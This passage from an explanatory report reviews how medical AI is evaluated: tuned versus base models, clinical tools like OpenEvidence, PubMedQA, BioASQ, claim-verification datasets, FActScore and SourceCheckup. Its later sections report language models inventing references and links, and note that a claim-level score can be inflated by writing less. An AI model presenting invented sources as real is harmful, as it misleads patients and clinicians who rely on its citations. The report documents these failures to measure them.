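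Earlier comparisons had favoured tuned models for several reasons. The follow-up checked how developers had evaluated nine families of medical models. Three developers had never compared their model with the base model it was built from, and none had tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Some comparisons were also unequal. For example, Meditron's developers trained it on MedMCQA's training questions and then compared it with Clinical Camel, another medically tuned model, which had not been trained on them.

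Prompts and chance also strongly affected the results. In tests without examples, the tuned models won 9.4% of comparisons under the careful procedure. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt that suited the tuned one and counted any lead as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%. Comparing the two figures is slightly unfair because the second method produces almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. Even so, most of the apparent benefit of tuning disappears under a fair test.

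The most likely explanation is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material. PubMed articles were the main source of medical text for almost all the tuned models, and general-purpose training sets often include them too.

Jeong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and only on questions with fixed answers. Medical tuning might still help a model write better answers to patients, as it did with Med-PaLM. It might also give developers a better starting point for further training. The follow-up tested this by training both models in each pair on the same practice questions. The medically tuned models scored only 1.6% higher on average on knowledge questions and had no overall advantage on questions about clinical notes.

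### Newer evidence in favour of tuning

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Medmarks*, whose May 2026 version covers 30 benchmarks and 61 models in 71 configurations. It ranks models by win rate, which reflects how a model does against the others in the comparison, so a win rate of 50% does not mean that half the answers were right. These are the results for medically tuned models and their base models on the 19 benchmarks with answers that a program can check:

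| Base model | Win rate | Medically tuned model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.1% | MedGemma 4B | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | MedGemma 27B | 50.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.0% | Baichuan-M2 | 55.2% |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 51.7% | AntAngelMed | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 60.3% | Baichuan-M3 | 59.8% |

Four of the five tuned models did better than their base. The MedGemma results are the most convincing, because the gains held across most of the benchmarks. AntAngelMed's gain is doubtful, since another table in the same paper lists the model at 48.9% and Ling Flash at 48.7%. Baichuan-M2 learned to reason at length as well as to answer medical questions, and its base model was designed for neither, so medical training may explain only part of its gain. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base on these benchmarks but above it on open-ended tasks, with 56.8% against 51.6%.

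The two research groups also used different methods. The *Medmarks* team gave each benchmark a standard prompt instead of searching for the one that suited each model, but it wrote a lenient scoring program after finding that small and medically tuned models often chose the right answer in the wrong format. The newer tuning methods probably help, especially in small models, but nobody has yet tested these models as strictly as the 2024 study did.

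*Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned case reports into 2,014 questions, each with six to ten possible diagnoses. Qwen 2.5 32B got 26.9% right, a version trained to reason but given no special medical training got 33.9%, and the medically tuned Baichuan-M2 got 37.5%. If the three are comparable, general reasoning training accounts for about two thirds of Baichuan-M2's improvement over Qwen 2.5 32B. This is only a rough estimate because their training differed in other ways too.

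The best medically tuned model, Lingshu-32B, scored 43.4%, behind the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 (44.8%), GPT-5 (51.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.6%). Liu and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of four models by type. The two tuned models more often misjudged which finding mattered most or confused the order of events, while the two general-purpose models more often lacked a medical fact. That pattern fits a model that was trained on a lot of medical text but reasons less well about a particular patient.

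### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Closed models still led narrowly in *Medmarks*. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate, 66.3%. The best open-weight model, GLM 4.7, reached 62.0%, just below GPT-5.2's 62.4%.

The gap at the top was wider on open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 scored 63.9% and Baichuan-M3, the best open-weight model, scored 56.8%. But Baichuan-M3 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (50.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (47.1%). The judges for these tasks were language models, usually a pair that included GPT-5 mini. Such judges can favour answers from their own model family, so OpenAI's lead may be somewhat inflated.

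Open-weight models also tended to need more computation. GLM 4.7 wrote around 2,700 tokens per question, more than five times as many as GPT-5.2. *Medmarks* estimates that it cost more per question than the cheapest closed models, even though anyone can download it for free. But two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, cost about ten times as much per question as the other closed models.

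All these models now have successors. In the October 2026 test on MedQA, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored only 2.4 points below GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that a hospital that can afford the hardware can run its own model and lose very little accuracy, at least on exam questions.

### Clinical tools against general-purpose models

Many doctors use a product built for them instead of choosing a model. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI search medical papers, guidelines or expert summaries for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Neither company discloses its underlying model or how it was trained, so outsiders can't tell how much medical tuning the models have had.

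On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of these two tools with three general-purpose models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin used 500 MedQA questions, 500 items from HealthBench, which is OpenAI's set of health conversations marked against rubrics, and 100 real queries from physicians. The clinical tools offered no automatic access, so the researchers typed in every question by hand. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on the first two tests:

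| | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence got 39 fewer questions right than Gemini and three fewer than Claude. The difference from Claude could easily be due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much larger.

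The 100 real queries came from NYU physicians who had typed them into the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians, three per answer, ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them. They considered correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. All three general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

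OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its main objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general-purpose models may have been trained on the answers. The journal's peer reviewers had raised the same problem, which led Oermann's team to add the real queries. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that NYU was developing a rival system and had asked for access to OpenEvidence's model. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

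Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026) reports an objection from Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, that HealthBench answers are graded by language models, which tend to favour answers from related models. UpToDate also criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers.

Contamination can't explain the result on the real queries, because they were not public. That test's weakness is its choice of questions. NYU published only a sample of them, and they tended to be short because its physicians wrote short queries to GPT. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved in the study, thought these queries were among its most compelling parts, but added that an overall ranking favours models that write fluently.

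In July 2026, OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that researchers would get access to the company's model only if they did not use multiple-choice benchmarks. In September, its new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, according to Bruce's *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026). Unless the company used a corrected answer key, Darwin must have matched the key's errors to get that score.

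### Two studies that favoured the clinical tools

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The result, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), appeared within two weeks and reached the opposite conclusion. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

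OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. Its product is designed for the kind of question its users ask, so Feng and colleagues did not find its lead very surprising. Length also played a part, because physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. The graders did not agree closely, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

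Still, favorable questions alone are unlikely to explain OpenEvidence's lead. It also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, with a score of +14.1 for accuracy, and, by a smaller margin, among physicians who did not use it. In the NYU study, model judges had placed it at least 14 points behind every general-purpose model on HealthBench. The two studies used different model versions and different graders, and the change in graders may explain much of the reversal.

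More independent support for the clinical tools came in July from ARISE, a research network that includes Stanford physicians. Its NOHARM benchmark uses cases from real requests for specialist advice and counts answers that could seriously harm a patient. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. The most common error was leaving out a critical recommendation. The companies could see sample cases and the grading rubric before they gave ARISE access to their tools, so they could have prepared. UpToDate did not take part.

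Some doctors use the two kinds of system for different tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple things, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

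## Questions from the research literature and the checking of health claims

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer questions from published research, so their users depend on the tools' ability to read a study and work out what it shows, which exams barely test. Several benchmarks test this ability directly. In some, the model answers questions that can be settled by one or more papers, and in others it judges whether the evidence supports a health claim. Scores depend heavily on whether the model is given the evidence or answers from memory.

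### PubMedQA

Many research papers have a question for a title. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset built from such papers in PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical articles. The team, which is not the one behind MedQA, labelled 1,000 of the questions "yes", "no" or "maybe", and half of these form the test set.

One paper's title asks whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. In the standard version of the test, the model receives the question and the paper's abstract without its conclusion. In the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of the others, so the correct answer is "yes". In a sample of 200 questions, 96.5% required this kind of reasoning about numbers.

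Two trainee doctors labelled each question, and only one of them could read the paper's conclusion. They discussed any disagreement and dropped the question if they could not settle it. "Yes" usually means that the paper found a significant difference between groups, and "no" means that it did not. "Maybe" means that the answer differed between conditions or treatments, not that the evidence was weak.

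The annotator who could not see the conclusions matched the final label on 78.0% of the test questions, and the one who could see them matched it on 90.4%. The 78.0% is the usual human baseline, but an odd one, because it measures how often one person agreed with labels they later helped to settle. Jin and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on human performance, since a group of people would probably do better.

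The top three entries on PubMedQA's official leaderboard all score slightly above that: GPT-4 with Medprompt at 82.0%, Med-PaLM 2 at 81.8% and Meditron at 81.6%. The test has 500 questions, so each score differs from the next by a single question, and each has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. All three results date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how current models perform.

Some researchers use a harder version of PubMedQA called PubMedQA*, which *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes. The model gets no abstract and has to find evidence for itself. Scores on the two versions can't be compared with each other.

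### Macro-averaged F1

A model that always answered "yes" would score 55.2% on PubMedQA, so researchers often also report macro-averaged F1, which gives every label equal weight, however rare it is.

The calculation starts with two numbers for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here worked out for one label at a time. F1 combines them:

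F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1, is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. Suppose a test has 100 health claims, and the evidence supports 60, refutes 30 and leaves 10 unsettled. A program that answers "supported" every time is 60% accurate, but its F1 scores are:

- 0.75 for "supported", from a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1;
- 0 for "refuted", which it never uses;
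- 0 for "unsettled", which it never uses either.

Its macro-F1 is (0.75 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.25.

Another model might answer "supported" 50 times and be right on 40, "refuted" 30 times and be right on 15, and "unsettled" 20 times and be right on 5. It would also be 60% accurate. But its F1 scores would be 0.73, 0.50 and 0.33, for a macro-F1 of 0.52, because it can partly tell the three kinds of claim apart.

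### BioASQ

BioASQ is a yearly competition that began in 2012. Its questions come from scientists and doctors at European universities, hospitals and research institutes, who ask about things they need to know for their own work. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how each expert writes a question, searches PubMed, selects enough articles to answer it and marks the relevant passages. The expert then writes a short exact answer and a one-paragraph summary, using only those passages.

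Some BioASQ questions need a "yes" or "no", some a single name (such as the virus that causes infectious mononucleosis), some a list of names and some only a summary. The experts who write them avoid controversial questions and discard any they can't answer adequately from the literature. BioASQ therefore tests the more settled parts of biomedicine, and its yes/no questions don't allow "maybe" as an answer.

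Most of BioASQ's yes/no questions have the answer "yes". In the 2019-era release that *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (2024) used, 614 of 745 answers were "yes". Always answering "yes" would score 82% for accuracy but only 0.45 for macro-F1, BioASQ's official measure for yes/no questions since its sixth competition.

BioASQ has no human score to compare with the systems' scores. The organisers did ask pairs of experts to answer the same questions, and the experts in a pair often chose different articles but reached the same or very similar answers.

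In 2026, 45 teams competed on 280 new questions. Most entered a system that combined a search program with one or more language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3, so the results are not scores for any single model. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, give the best score in each of four batches of questions:

| Type of answer | With evidence chosen by experts | With evidence the system found |
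|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (macro-F1) | 1.00 in every batch | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| A single name (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| A list of names (F1) | 0.36 to 0.65 | 0.23 to 0.48 |

For questions that asked for a single name, a system could give several answers in order. It scored 1 if the first answer was correct, 1/2 if the first correct answer was second, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores across questions.

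A few perfect yes/no scores were likely, because the four batches had only 65 yes/no questions in total, one batch had just 11, and more than 100 systems competed using the experts' evidence. Still, yes/no scores in BioASQ have been close to the maximum for a while. *Overview of BioASQ 2024* (Nentidis, 2025) reports that several systems answered every yes/no question in a batch correctly in 2024. Scores on questions that ask for names or lists are much lower, but they may rise, because the 2026 results are preliminary and the experts had not yet added all the acceptable synonyms.

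### How a program checks a claim

Patients often meet medical research as a claim in a headline or a post: melatonin helps against jet lag, or microwaved vegetables are less healthy. Claim verification means deciding whether evidence supports a statement, refutes it or does not settle it. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, defined the task for scientific claims, and most systems since then follow similar steps. For the claim about melatonin, they are:

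1. The program receives the claim. It should make a single statement that evidence can settle, so someone may first have to split a longer claim into parts.
2. A search program looks through a collection of papers or articles and keeps the closest matches.
3. A model picks out the sentences that bear on the claim, such as one reporting that melatonin worked better than a dummy pill across ten studies.
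4. A model compares the claim with those sentences and gives a label: supported, refuted or not enough evidence.

The same steps can check the claims in a model's own answer. In each case, a mistake at one step affects every later step. In *HealthFC*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2023) tested DeBERTa, a small language model they had trained for the task. On the claim that brain training boosts intelligence, it selected no sentences as evidence and answered "not enough information", when the correct label was "refuted". A model may therefore give the "not enough information" label because its search for evidence failed.

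Their experiments also show how much the choice of evidence matters. DeBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.39 when it saw only the claim and 0.44 when it also saw snippets from Google's search results. The score rose to 0.65 when the model picked sentences from an article by medical experts, and to 0.82 when the researchers picked them. DeBERTa is far smaller than today's chat models, so these scores are out of date, but the order of the four conditions is probably still a fair guide to where such systems lose accuracy.

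### Four collections of claims

Wadden and colleagues built SciFact. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) introduced PUBHEALTH, and *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2021) introduced HealthVer. Vladika and colleagues built HealthFC.

| | Source of the claims | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
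| SciFact | Sentences in papers that cite other papers, rewritten as claims | 1,409 claims, 5,183 abstracts | 556 supported, 337 refuted, 516 without enough information |
| PUBHEALTH | Fact-checking sites, news agencies and a site that reviews health news | 11,832 claims | 6,176 true, 3,570 false, 1,738 mixed, 348 unproven |
| HealthVer | Web text that Bing returned for questions about COVID-19 | 1,855 claims, 14,330 pairs of claim and evidence | Supports, refutes or neutral, for each pair |
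| HealthFC | Questions from the public and news stories, checked by Cochrane Austria | 750 claims | 202 supported, 125 refuted, 423 without enough information |

SciFact and HealthVer use similar labels, but the labels come from very different procedures. Scientists mostly cite papers that agree with them, so the citation sentences used for SciFact supplied few false claims. An expert therefore wrote opposites of some of the true claims, avoiding obvious clues such as the word "not". HealthVer's claims are closer to what people read online, and some contain several statements. If a study supports one of those statements and has no bearing on the rest, the pairing of claim and study is still labelled "supports".

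PUBHEALTH has a more serious weakness. Kotonya and Toni assumed that every headline from the Associated Press and Reuters was true. Those 4,103 headlines make up about a third of the collection and two thirds of its true claims. One reads "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", which is true as a report of a hearing but isn't a medical finding. A model could get many such items right just by recognising the style of a news agency. (The counts in the table come from adding up the paper's figures for each website, because its printed totals for mixed and unproven claims are too low.)

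"Not enough information" is the label most likely to mislead, because its meaning varies between datasets. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) points out that in SciFact it means the benchmark's collection of abstracts has no evidence on the claim, although a paper elsewhere might settle it. In HealthFC, it means that medical experts searched for trials and found nothing conclusive. A model that answers "supported" because it knows of a good trial could therefore be correct but marked wrong on SciFact. SciFact-Open, a later version, reduces the problem by extending the search to a much wider literature, as *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains.

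### Questions from systematic reviews and guidelines

None of the papers that introduced these four collections tested a chat model. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on much the same kind of question. It used 8,530 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that collects all the trials on a question, judges their quality and draws a conclusion. GPT-4o turned each review's abstract into a question with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence", and the models had to answer without seeing the abstract.

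GPT-5 got 67.8% right and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. Both models have since been replaced. The F1 scores for each answer are more revealing:

| Answer in the key | Questions | GPT-4o-mini, F1 | GPT-5, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| No | 2,309 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 8,530 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 60.6% here, slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's, but a macro-F1 of only 0.25. GPT-4o-mini's higher macro-F1 shows that it could tell the answers apart to some extent, which is not clear from its accuracy alone.

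Error rates were highest on questions whose correct answer was "no evidence", meaning that the review had found too little evidence to answer them. GPT-5 correctly identified only 37% of these. In one case, it stated that there were no randomised trials of an operation on the shoulder blade in people with muscular dystrophy, but still answered "yes". For a patient, this may be the worst kind of error, because it makes an untested treatment look proven.

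The models also did better on well-known research. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.1% for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for those with more than 100 citations. The age of a review made little difference, so the most likely explanation is that prominent findings appear more often in the training data.

Wang and Chen ran the same kind of test on guidelines. On recommendations from the American Heart Association, GPT-4o-mini scored 94% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97%. All 158 of GPT-4o-mini's errors were on recommendations labeled in the answer key as supported by evidence. Its precision and recall imply that at least 94% of the recommendations had that label, so always answering "yes" would have done about as well.

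On questions from longer, less structured guidelines, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.3%. "No evidence" was again the weakest label, this time because the model used it far too often rather than too rarely, and only 5% of those answers were correct. Some of these errors were due to flawed questions, which GPT-4o wrote from short chunks of each guideline. For example, "no evidence" is a sensible answer to one question about whether "an intervention" is acceptable because it does minimal harm, since the question doesn't name the intervention.

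### The effect of seeing the evidence

Wang and Chen also tested what happened when the models received abstracts along with the questions from Cochrane reviews.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| The question and an unrelated abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| The question and up to three abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% |
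| The question and the review's own abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |

The last row mostly tests reading, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from those same abstracts. The search results are closer to real use because they excluded the original review, and they helped both models. The figures don't show that GPT-4o-mini is better than GPT-5 at using search results. GPT-5's figures with abstracts are less certain, because Wang and Chen extrapolated them from 500 questions that it had first answered incorrectly.

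The gap between the last two rows suggests that finding the right paper is a large part of the difficulty. BioASQ's results for lists of names also suggest this.

### How the wording of a question changes the result

GPT-4o's questions follow the pattern "In a certain group of patients, does one treatment improve a certain outcome more than another?" That wording presupposes that someone has studied the matter. To see whether this made the test easier, three graduate-level reviewers each wrote questions for 25 of the abstracts. They often asked whether any trials existed, or whether the evidence was good enough to draw a conclusion.

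On these 75 questions, GPT-5 scored 48.7%, Claude Sonnet 42.1%, GPT-4o-mini 38.2% and DeepSeek-v3 31.6%. Wang and Chen report that scores were roughly 10 percentage points lower than on questions written by a model. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, so machine-written questions may still be useful for ranking them, even if the scores are too high.

The wording may not be the only cause. Questions that ask whether evidence exists probably have "no evidence" as the correct answer more often, and models are least accurate when that is the answer. The sample is also small, with an uncertainty of about 11 points either side for GPT-5. The reviewers were trained in statistics or epidemiology, so their questions still differ somewhat from those a worried patient would ask.

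Negative wording in the source also led to errors. According to one guideline, dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, gave people with chronic neck pain no benefit beyond ordinary physical therapy. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" when asked whether the treatment provided additional benefit.

### Numbers and words

Doctors need to know both which symptoms a disease causes and how often it causes them. Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, tested the two kinds of knowledge separately. They generated the questions from a database of medical relationships that experts had extracted from more than 50,000 studies. A numerical question might ask what share of people with a disease have a certain symptom, with percentage ranges as the options. A semantic (verbal) question might ask which of several symptoms are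 most common.

The study came out in July 2025 but used early-2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On verbal questions, GPT-4 scored 68.4% and Claude 68.7%. On numerical questions, GPT-4 scored 56.7% and Claude 61.3%.

Claude's lead on numerical questions depends on the scoring. Every question had an "I do not know" option, and the scores leave out questions on which a model chose it. Claude answered 64% of the numerical questions, while GPT-4 answered 96%. Of all 22,000 numerical questions, GPT-4 got 54.7% right and Claude 39.0%. On the questions both answered, Claude was ahead by less than two points. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong number is worse than no number, as it often is for a drug dose or the reliability of a test.

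Two doctors and four medical students also answered 100 of the numerical questions. They averaged 82.3%, compared with 64.3% for Claude and 55.8% for GPT-4. Always choosing the most common option would have scored 47%.

The human lead is large, but the difference between numerical and verbal questions is less certain. Verbal questions could have several correct answers, while numerical ones had only one, so the two kinds may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to numbers. Several of the researchers also worked for Kahun, the company that owns the database. A repeat with current models is badly needed and would be easy to run.

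### When studies disagree or the evidence changes

A correct label on these tests often supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. PubMedQA's "yes" on statins describes one study of 221 bypass patients at a single hospital and does not mean that a surgeon should prescribe them. Wadden and colleagues likewise limited SciFact's labels to the relation between one claim and one abstract, because deciding whether a claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

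HealthVer pairs the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19 with one study labeled "refutes" and another labeled "supports". The first compared 51 countries and found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death rates. The second found that people with a probable deficiency were more likely to test positive. The two studies measured different outcomes, and neither tested the effect of giving people vitamin D. A model can label both pairs correctly without being able to give a good answer to someone who wonders whether to take a supplement.

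Language models have trouble noticing when randomised trials and observational studies disagree. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 whether each Cochrane review had reported such a conflict. When GPT-5 said yes, it was right only 8% of the time.

Tests also differ in how they separate "no" from "no evidence". In one trial of two ways to fix an artificial shoulder joint, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The correct answer in Wang and Chen's key is "no evidence", so GPT-5 lost the point by answering "no", which would have been correct under PubMedQA's rules. Human reviewers who checked the key also had difficulty with this distinction, and their overall agreement with the key was 85%. Some of the models' errors on "no evidence" questions are therefore probably due to the labels.

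Experts who check real health claims sometimes need more than one verdict. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts judged claims from Reddit posts, comparing each claim with ten abstracts. They first recorded what the abstracts supported and could then add a separate verdict from their own clinical experience, which was useful for claims that no one is likely to test in a trial. Benchmarks that give each claim a single label don't separate published evidence from clinical experience. HealthFC keeps part of this distinction by grading the strength of the evidence behind each "supported" or "refuted" verdict, and most of those grades are low.

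Labels also go out of date. HealthVer's evidence comes from a collection of papers dated July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, and HealthFC's verdicts reflect what was known at the end of 2022. The Austrian fact-checkers update their website when new studies appear, but a downloaded copy of the benchmark stays the same. A model that was trained on a newer trial, or can search for one, may give a better answer than the label and be marked wrong.

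Nobody knows how many points models lose because of outdated answer keys. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-4o-mini did about as well on old reviews as on most newer ones. This could mean that few conclusions had changed, or that the model remembered the old conclusions, which would be scored as correct under an outdated key.

In BioASQ's Synergy task, experts ask about developing topics without knowing whether an answer exists yet. Systems search the latest papers over four rounds, and the experts decide when there is enough evidence to answer. In 2026, the experts judged that they had enough evidence for 61 of the 63 new questions. Nentidis and colleagues also brought back three questions from earlier years so that experts could update the answers using newer studies. This process takes far more expert time than a fixed answer key, and the 2026 task covered only 66 questions.

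## Made-up facts, invented sources and omissions in long answers

Each claim in a claim-verification dataset gets one label, but a chatbot's reply to a patient may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a false statement or non-existent source that a model presents as real. An omission is necessary information that the answer leaves out. Fabrications are easier to find because a checker can look up every statement in the answer. A checker can notice an omission only by knowing what a good answer would contain.

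### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used way of doing the looking up. A person or a program splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and compares each with a chosen source of knowledge. The score is

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the answer

and a model's overall score is the average over the prompts it responds to.

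Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever and gets this invented reply:

> A fever is usually a response to an infection. Acetaminophen can bring it down, and the dose depends on the child's weight. Aspirin isn't recommended because it can cause Reye's syndrome in children.

It contains five atomic facts:

1. A fever is usually a response to an infection.
2. Acetaminophen can lower a fever.
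3. The dose depends on the child's weight.
4. Children with a fever should not take aspirin.
5. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children.

Standard paediatric advice supports all five facts in the answer, so it scores 5/5, or 100%. But the answer is dangerous if the child is eight weeks old, because it doesn't warn that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) uses the absence of this warning as an example of a critical omission. A second reply with the same five facts, the warning, and a false claim that teething often causes high fevers would score only 6/7, or 86%, yet most parents would be better off with it.

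The score measures precision but not recall, as *FActScore* acknowledges. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less or declining to answer.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. All three often fail in medicine. Because every fact counts equally, an answer with 19 correct facts and one dose that is ten times too high scores 95%. A collection of studies can easily contain two that disagree, like HealthVer's pair on vitamin D and COVID-19.

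### Med-HALT and MedHallu

*Med-HALT* (2023), from the MedMCQA team, was an early medical test for fabrication. One part tests reasoning with multiple-choice questions from medical exams in several countries. The other part has four tests of whether a model can correctly recall information.

*MedHallu* (2025) tests whether a model can tell accurate medical answers from fabricated ones. Each of its 10,000 entries has a medical question, the correct answer and a false answer that a language model wrote to sound plausible. The main score is F1. If half the answers are false, a program that calls every answer fabricated has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives it an F1 of 0.67, so a score in the 0.60s is weak.

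Models were worst at spotting false answers that were close in meaning to the true one. Including relevant background knowledge in the prompt helped, and general-purpose models could then beat medically tuned ones. Letting models answer "not sure" made their remaining verdicts more precise, although someone then has to check the answers they skipped. *Medmarks* included MedHallu in its May 2026 suite and reports how much F1 changes when the model receives the background knowledge.

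Neither benchmark measures how often a model makes things up when answering patients' questions. *MedHalu* (2024), a separate project despite the nearly identical name, criticized earlier tests for this and instead studied models' responses to real health queries from laypeople.

### Invented references

Fabrication is easiest to prove when the model cites a paper, because readers can check whether the paper exists. References follow a strict pattern of surnames, title, journal and year, so a model that predicts likely text can produce a convincing reference to a nonexistent paper.

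In 2023, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* reported that 47% of ChatGPT's medical references were fabricated and another 46% cited real papers with wrong details. Earlier studies had found errors in 4% to 48% of the citations in papers written by humans, but most of those were minor errors in references to real papers.

Newer models still invent references. In August 2026, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reported fabrication rates of 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves readers without sources to check.

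Results depend on the subject and on what researchers ask for. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, also from 2026, found no invented links or studies in answers from four chatbots, though some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped working. Many official web pages cover the vaccine, which probably made it easier for the chatbots to give real sources.

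### SourceCheckup

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a program called SourceCheckup to test for this. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question about it. The 1,200 pages came in equal parts from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors and a Reddit forum where people put questions to physicians.
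2. The tested model gives a short answer with links to its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements, and the program downloads the linked pages. A sentence that gives the rate of an iron-overload disease in men and in women becomes two statements.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page. Three statements and two pages make six comparisons, and a statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it.

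The results, for answers collected in January 2024, were:

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The models had made up most of the broken links rather than citing pages that had since disappeared. When the researchers looked up 250 of each model's broken links in an internet archive, they found at most 6.5% of them.

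GPT-4 carried out most of this test, including judging its own answers, so the results depend on its accuracy. On 284 pairs of statement and source, it matched the majority view of three doctors 88.0% of the time. The doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time. GPT-4 was about as accurate when judging statements by Claude as when judging its own, so it does not seem to have favoured its own. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that the program had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 of them were.

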